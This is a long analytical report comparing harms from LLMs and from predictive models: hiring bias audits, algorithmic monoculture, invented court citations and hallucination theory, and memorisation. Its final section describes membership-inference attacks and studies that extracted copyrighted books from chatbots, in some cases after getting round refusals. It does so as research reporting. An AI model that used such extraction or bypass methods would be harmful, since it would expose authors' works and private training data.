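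Later chatbots mostly do not favour White names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 LLMs on yes-or-no decisions about paired candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. One model is weak evidence of how LLMs in general behaved in 2023, but the evidence on later models is broader because they come from eight companies.

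Gaps between groups can grow when the test becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in leading models on simple hiring tests. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates for otherwise equal candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models explained their decisions with neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias.

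*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the Black–White callback gap was 0.2 points. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles for each field and very plain prompts, so it does not rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with more detailed prompts.

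Pay can show a different pattern from callbacks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five LLMs to suggest a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The average was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. Besides names and pronouns, the researchers varied the adjectives, giving men words such as "decisive" and women words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations, so the adjectives account for only part of the gap.

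The callback studies give some reason to worry about bias against men, while the salary study points to bias against women. These audits do not support a general claim that LLMs discriminate against women or Black applicants in hiring, or that developers have solved the problem.

### Where an LLM's bias comes from

Amazon could examine the résumés from which its model had learned to penalize women. An employer using an LLM usually has no such résumés to examine, because neither the model's initial training on general text nor its later training used the employer's hiring records.

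*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) separated these stages by testing ten openly available LLMs before and after the later training. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date. Later training made the models respond more to skills, degree subject and past job titles, as an employer would want. It also moved callbacks a further 3.6 percentage points against older applicants on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The researchers could examine intermediate versions of one model family, and its age bias grew during instruction training, the stage that also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications.

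Gao and colleagues suggest that the preference for Black and female names in many newer models may also come from later training, but they compared finished models and did not test the cause. Bone and colleagues found small average shifts towards Black and female applicants after later training, mostly because of a few unusual models. A correction can overshoot in a predictive system too, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare model.

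Later training may also leave in place bias that does not depend on names. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models were fairly positive about African Americans when a prompt stated race, but negative when only the use of African American English suggested it. The difference was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. An employer could test such a model with stereotypically Black names and find nothing wrong, yet the model could still mark down Black applicants for how they write.

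*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same split between names and dialect in 19 models. When only the name changed, all 19 were more likely to label a Black-named person hireable than a White-named one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Rewriting short self-introductions from Standard American English into African American English, without changing their meaning, made all 19 less likely to label the writer hireable. The drop averaged 30.5 points across the models and was statistically significant in 14 of them.

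Törnberg's explanation is that developers have concentrated on the form of bias that is easiest to check. This fits the results, but the study did not examine how the models were trained. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, written to contain many dialect features, and few résumés contain so many. The risk is probably greater when an LLM reads cover letters or interview transcripts. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports a related bias against Nigerian varieties of English in judgements about housing, so the problem extends beyond one dialect and beyond hiring.

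Dialect bias also predates LLMs. Törnberg cites earlier research in which single-purpose classifiers disproportionately labelled African American English as toxic. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that text in the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it, a shortage that could affect both kinds of system. LLMs can also pick up bias during preference training, because the reward models that score their answers tend to rate text in the dialect lower.

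### What an audit of one prompt can show

A predictive model usually applies the same scoring rule until someone retrains it. An LLM takes instructions in ordinary language, so an employer can change how the model screens applicants by editing a sentence in the prompt.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, an employer divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, and a ratio above 0.80 does not rule it out.

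Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and asks an LLM which of them "would thrive in our fast-moving team". The employer then asks the same model which of the same applicants "meet the requirements listed in the advertisement".

| Prompt (invented example) | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would thrive in our fast-moving team" | 180 (18%) | 300 (30%) | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 | Below 0.80 |
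| "Meet the requirements listed" | 270 (27%) | 300 (30%) | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 | Above 0.80 |

An auditor who tested only the first prompt would report a serious problem, one who tested only the second would report none, and both would be right about the prompt they tested. An audit of one prompt can show how one version of a model treated one set of applicants under one set of instructions. It cannot certify the model for other instructions, and a pass is weak evidence of how the model will treat applicants after a recruiter rewrites the prompt.

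The example also shows two limits of the ratio. First, if the two groups had different qualifications, a ratio of 0.60 would not show that group membership had affected the model's output. Swapping names on identical résumés would test that more directly, but could miss bias triggered by dialect. Second, the same gap in percentage points can give different ratios. The gap in the first row is 12 points, equal to the largest that Karvonen and Marks found, but rates of 48 and 60 per cent, also 12 points apart, would give a ratio of exactly 0.80.

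Real prompts may affect results less than invented ones. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLMs' acceptance rates changed across 820 prompt templates, and Karvonen and Marks found that extra context could create a gap. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, two rewordings of the instructions made no measurable difference. They had seemed to reverse the racial gap because the Black and White names in that comparison were attached to different applications, and the effect disappeared when the researchers matched the applications. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their race, since the first person on the list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

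When candidates differed only in name, the models also labelled the request a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, and they ranked all the candidates equally. That result is weak evidence of how they would rank real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore recommend testing several formats and planting a known bias to check that the audit can detect it.

Karvonen and Marks found that telling the model to be fair was not enough, and that changing its internal calculations worked better. They measured how the model's internal values differed between texts about Black and White people, and between texts about men and women, then adjusted those values to the midpoint while the model read an application. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. An employer using a commercial chatbot can't use this method because it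 requires access to the model's internal values.

### When many employers use the same model

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same model, can do harm even if the model is fairly accurate. If an algorithm judges applicants better than any single firm's recruiters do, each firm has a reason to adopt it. But once they all have, they make the same mistakes, and a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no second opinion from the next firm. The firms may collectively end up with worse employees than when each relied on its own less accurate judgement.

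The danger for applicants is that every firm they apply to rejects them. If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of the same applicants, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If all 20 firms use the same ranking, they all interview the same quarter and reject the other three quarters.

Using different LLMs helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The researchers also had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions.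 In a simulated market where 20 firms each picked an LLM at random, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and an interview does not guarantee a job. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one vacancy to fill, applicants whom a shared model ranked highly received several offers and could choose the job they liked best. Firms were less likely to hire the best candidates when they all used one randomly chosen LLM, but they did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed the drawback of their similarity. Monoculture makes the same people more likely to be rejected each time, without necessarily reducing the number of people hired.

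Bone and colleagues found evidence that older applicants may be excluded more often. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. Later training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications, which is not in itself unfair. But the rate averaged 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. The test used short profiles and models small enough to run on one chip, so real hiring products may behave differently.

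### *Mobley v. Workday*

Shared predictive tools carry the same risk. Workday, an American company that sells personnel software, says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, applicants allege that its screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The original plaintiff says Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

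In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age-discrimination claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The court is due to hear both questions on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

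Workday disputes that there was a single system. It says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that employers make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. According to Workday, the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare how often similar older and younger applicants progressed with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because, Workday says, the data handed over in the case did not include it.

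The disputed features match applications to job openings and find past applicants for recruiters. These are fixed tasks, and the claims would be much the same whether or not an LLM performed them.

### A mixed verdict

Hiring discrimination has the same cause in both kinds of system. Amazon's model and the LLMs learned associations between groups of people and jobs from data that people had produced, and attempts to correct a bias can overshoot in both. But the bias in Amazon's model came from the company's own records, while an LLM's may come from text across the internet or from a developer's later training.

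With both kinds of system, the harm also reaches applicants through an employer's decision. They lose an interview or some of their pay, usually without seeing what the software produced, so a language model's fluency has little to do with it. Reliance on one language model can spread the harm across many employers, as can reliance on a popular predictive tool.

Only some of the remedies for a scoring system also work for an LLM. An employer can still compare selection rates between groups and check a sample of rejected applications by hand. But it cannot correct training data it does not have, and an audit of one prompt may not hold for another. The harm is therefore mixed, because its cause and route are common to machine learning while its remedy is partly new. It would be close to generic if the employer fixed the model version, prompt and application format, tested that combination,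 and repeated the test whenever any of them changed.

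## Invented court citations

In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to look for court decisions that would help a client suing the airline Avianca over an injury. A colleague signed and filed the resulting brief without checking the research. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* gives *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* as one example. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

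In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He penalized them for the original error, for failing to check the brief, and for defending it afterwards. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers.

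Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, and NIST uses "confabulation" to mean much the same. Some of the researchers who have studied hallucination most closely think its cause is common to machine learning, though the harm itself seems specific to LLMs. A hiring model, for example, can score an applicant wrongly but cannot invent one.

### What the court records count

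Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

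These figures count decisions, many of which ended in a warning. They don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. Some of the rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

The number of cases has recently started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better models, and told Robert there are not that many cases, all things considered. But the latest figures will probably grow. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the fourth-quarter total, so some of them must have been older decisions he had only just found.

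Penalties have become harsher in some courts. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. In October, a New York federal judge who had already ended a case as a sanction ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

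### From the model to the court

A legal citation has a fixed form: two names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. A model trained to predict text can learn this form from thousands of examples and produce a citation to a court decision that doesn't exist. It can then write a quotation in the style of a judge.

An invented citation looks to the lawyer like the result of research. The lawyers in *Mata* said their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so checking was harder than it should have been. A person may also get an invented citation without having set out to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a British crown prosecutor cited a made-up case, which reportedly came from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

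Once the brief is in court, the other side's lawyers spend time hunting for cases that don't exist, and the judge has to work out what happened. The litigant may suffer most. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of someone who had no lawyer and had cited two invented cases, and made them pay legal costs. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an invention that went beyond citations, made-up police testimony in an appeal to New Mexico's highest court.

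### Telling true statements from false ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations originate as ordinary classification errors. The paper uses a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another, to compare writing a true statement with judging whether an existing statement is valid.

Suppose every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and let E be the set of errors. Suppose also that half the items in a test are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test without being trained to classify anything, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise.

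Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In the proof, the classifier can make two mistakes. It accepts a falsehood only if the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. It rejects a true statement if the model gives that statement too little probability. Most of the probability missing from true statements ends up on false ones, so this mistake also leads to errors in writing. The 2 is there because each mistake affects only half of the test.

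The last two terms correct for probability that does not end up on falsehoods. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other, δ, measures the model's miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier would accept and those statements' actual share of the training distribution. This difference should be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise the developer could improve the model's predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

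A version of the theorem for models that answer questions replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier got 20 per cent of its test items wrong and δ were 0.01, the model would give false birthdays at least 38 per cent of the time:

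err ≥ 2 × 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01 ≈ 0.38

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Cleaning the data therefore cannot remove these errors, and the falsehoods in real training text are likely to make them more common.

### Facts seen only once

Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model that has not seen the date cannot work it out. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate (sr), which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

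err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much of a population a sample had missed by counting the items that appeared in it only once. If a fifth of the obituaries in a pile are about people mentioned nowhere else in it, about a fifth of the next obituaries will probably be about people the pile doesn't mention at all.

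The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training set, the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this bound substantially when the training set is small. With a million examples, the term containing N is 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8 per cent, even before subtracting δ. With 100 million examples, the same term is 0.015 and the bound is about 18 per cent.

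This result explains invented birthdays better than invented court cases. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who first linked hallucination to the singleton rate, point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that articles and books usually appear many times in training text, because indexes, web pages and other authors mention them. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for the first stage of training to make models invent references. The same is presumably true of well-known court decisions, which later decisions cite, though an obscure ruling might appear only once.

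Many fake citations must therefore have another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store every title along with everything else. They also mention prompts that have no true completion, such as a request to name the members of a group that does not exist. A lawyer who asks for a precedent on a point that no court has accepted is making a similar request.

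### Objections to the theorem

The theorem covers only base models, the product of the first stage of training, whereas lawyers use models that developers have trained further. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. If the miscalibration term δ is large, the bound may be uninformative. They also describe a trivial system that would never hallucinate because it would look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and answer "I don't know" to everything else.

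In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue instead that every LLM must hallucinate, using a technique called diagonalisation. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "true" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the "true" answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

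The argument works, but it has little bearing on court citations. The proof constructs its true answers to contradict the models, while the list of real court decisions is fixed and anyone can search it. The proof also counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, apparently including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as valid, so the disagreement is largely about the definition. No model can answer every question correctly, but it is possible to have a model that declines when it lacks an answer.

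Other assumptions simplify what counts as an error. The test draws its false statements evenly from all plausible ones, although some are much more plausible than others. The size of the bound also depends on which falsehoods count as plausible. The theory treats every response as either right or wrong, so a brief with one wrong page number and a brief with six invented cases would each count as one error. This seriously limits its use for judging how much harm the errors do.

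### Why models guess

Further training has had limited success in teaching models to admit ignorance, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

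They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 should decline to answer, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary marking, the same answer would have an expected score of +0.6.

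| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The right confidence threshold for giving a citation depends on the use. A fake citation can harm a lawyer far more than a real one helps. If the harm were 99 times the benefit, the model should give a citation only when the probability that it is real is above 99 per cent. A novelist who wants a convincing name for a fictional lawsuit needs no threshold.

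### Classifiers that decline

Engineers applied the same reasoning to classifiers long before chatbots existed. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes can send an unclear envelope to a clerk, and a fraud model can pass borderline claims to an investigator. If a right label earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1−t) points, the machine should act when its confidence is above t and hand the case over otherwise. Developers can set that threshold after training, check it on held-back cases, and adjust it later without changing the model.

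Using a probability threshold to reject unreliable output is harder with an LLM. A postcode reader gives one probability to each possible digit, but an LLM spreads its probability over all the ways of wording the same fact. A low probability for one sentence may mean only that the model could have phrased it differently. A page of legal argument also contains dozens of separate claims, so a single threshold for the whole page would be of little use.

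Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate, and other work that detected hallucinations by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. But an ordinary user sees only the text, so developers have to train the model to state its uncertainty in words. An outside tester can check the result of that training by setting different confidence thresholds in the prompt and counting right, wrong and declined answers at each one.

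### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing in roughly this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with an overall score from −100 to 100. These limits imply that a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, which matches a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

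The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". The November figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its late October article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Setting | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | October | 50% |
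| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not given | October | 4% |

The 59 per cent is the share of questions on which GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly. It does not mean that most of the model's answers are false. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 30 has a rate of 60 per cent. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 60 has a rate of 30 per cent, although both gave 18 wrong answers. The distinction matters for GPT-6.2 Astra because it answered the second-highest share of questions correctly among all the models tested.

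The rate is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard. But it gives a good idea of what a model will do at the limit of its knowledge, where the leading models' rates range from 4 to 59 per cent. That range is hard to explain by statistical necessity. It fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that guessing after the first stage of training depends on what developers reward, though the figures alone do not prove it.

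Those rewards have changed only a little. In October's version of the company's overall ranking, correct answers on AA-Omniscience count for 10 per cent of a model's score and avoiding hallucinations for 5 per cent. Developers can still gain more in the ranking by training a model to answer more questions correctly than by training it to decline questions it would get wrong.

### The same cause, but a different error

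Even if hallucinations begin as classification errors, they do not necessarily cause the same harm as other classification errors, because we can infer little from a shared cause about what the resulting error looks like or what people do with it.

A classifier errs by picking the wrong label from a known list. COMPAS could wrongly label a defendant high-risk, but it could not invent a previous conviction. Everyone who saw the score knew that a machine had produced it, and could in principle look up how often such scores were wrong. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented, came with a named airline, a court, judges and quotations. Each detail made the case more believable, partly because someone who can quote a decision has usually read it.

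The closest alternative for a lawyer is to search a legal database. The search engine also uses machine learning and often ranks the wrong case first, but the case exists, and a lawyer who opens it can see that it is irrelevant. A junior colleague could invent a case, but would know it was invented and would risk being fired. A chatbot can cite a case that does not exist, and neither that knowledge nor that risk prevents it from doing so.

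Connecting the chatbot to a database helps but does not fully solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Those tools have probably improved since. But in April 2026 a federal appeals court, dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the company behind the legal research service Westlaw, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers. Retrieval also does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

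### Cause, route and remedy for fake citations

Invented citations and the errors of predictive systems share at least part of their cause. Classifiers and LLMs both make errors when the training data contain no pattern that separates true from false, and scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages both to guess. The evidence is weaker for citations than for birthdays, because the result about facts that appear once in the training data does not explain why models would invent court decisions.

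The falsehood reaches the court by a new route, through fluent, detailed text that a large language model will produce for any legal question, including one with no good answer. A lawyer would be much less likely to file a citation if the system displayed a 40 per cent probability that the case exists.

The remedies for other machine learning errors only partly carry over to invented citations. Cleaning the data cannot solve the problem, and a confidence threshold is difficult to apply to a page of prose, but review by a competent person works very well. It works better here than in hospitals or welfare offices because anyone can look up whether a case exists, while nobody can look up whether a patient will become ill next year. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool for checking citations, which matters because most of the Americans in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. Hicks,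 writing for the project, notes that the tool does not show whether a real case supports the argument. Someone must read the case carefully to determine that, and separately check whether another court has since overturned it. Errors in the use of real cases may become a larger part of the problem as models invent fewer cases. In recent tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside or conceded points unnecessarily.

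The harm is therefore mixed. That conclusion should hold even for someone who rejects the statistical argument and regards inventing a case as a new kind of error, because an ordinary check by a person would have kept all six cases out of the *Mata* brief.

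## Training data repeated word for word

Besides inventing things such as court cases, a language model can repeat its training data word for word. Predictive systems cannot do this, because they return a score or a class, but a score can still reveal something about the people whose records were used to train the model.

### What a score can give away

Researchers use the term "membership inference" for working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients to predict who will respond to a drug. Someone who knows a colleague's medical details, and can work out that the colleague's record was in the training data, learns that the colleague has HIV.

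In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues gave the first demonstration that an attacker could infer whether a record was in a model's training data. They built imitations of the target model, called "shadow models", and knew which records each had been trained on. They then trained a classifier to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether a record had been in its training data, and used that classifier on the target. The attack needed only the probabilities that the target gave to each possible answer.

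The attack works because models often behave differently on the records used to train them. A common reason is overfitting, where the model learns accidental details of its training cases as well as patterns that hold for new ones. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of its training records and 80 per cent of other records. An attacker who guesses "in the training data" whenever the model is right, and "not in the training data" whenever it is wrong, will correctly identify 99 per cent of the training records and 20 per cent of the others. If the attacker tests equal numbers of each, 59.5 per cent of the guesses will be correct, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. If the model were equally accurate on both groups, this attack would do no better than random guessing.

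*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalized the link between overfitting and membership inference in many settings. It also described a training procedure designed to leak membership, which shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not guarantee privacy.

An attacker may also try to recover a missing part of a record, such as a diagnosis, by testing which value makes the model respond as it does to training data. This is harder, because a model tends to respond similarly to a real record and a near copy. *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore also considers attacks that recover the missing values only approximately. Both kinds of attack require the attacker to already have much of the record.

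### How much of a book a model can repeat

An LLM is trained on text and produces text. If training has made each next word of a passage very probable, the model may output the whole passage, even to someone who has never seen it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce passages from its training data that included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

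*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that a model's parameters store a piece of training data in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. The usual evidence for both is an exact or nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidences.

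Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. They moved through each book in small steps, at each step giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Their measure, coverage, is the share of the book in passages whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

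| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The models had memorised little of most of the books, as with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the maker of Llama. Even Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2 per cent for most of them at a threshold of 0.1 per cent. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984*, and the researchers used it to generate a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter* from the book's opening words. When they ran the same test on books published after the models' training, they found only copyright notices and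 popular quotations, which is good evidence that the high figures reflect memorisation.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 by asking for continuations of a book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter*:

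| Model | Had to get round refusals? | Share of book reproduced | Cost of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they are not a ranking of the models by risk. Most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The companies have since released many newer models.

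*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a more dramatic but less reliable result. It reports that, in tests on 81 books, three leading models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book after fine-tuning (further training) on other books. Cooper objects that the measure counts matches as short as five words and combines 100 outputs for every excerpt, and that the prompts contain detailed summaries that may give away the wording. Cooper helped develop the competing measures, but these objections are serious, and the study lacked a test on unfamiliar books that could have answered them. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

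### Repetition, size and prompt length

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Seven large models from four companies memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing quotations widely copied online. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

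Larger models generally memorise more, but not from every book. At the 50 per cent threshold, coverage of *Sandman Slim* was 0.26 per cent for the small Pythia model and 0.12 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of 49.1 per cent for *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had 3.9 and 5.8 per cent.

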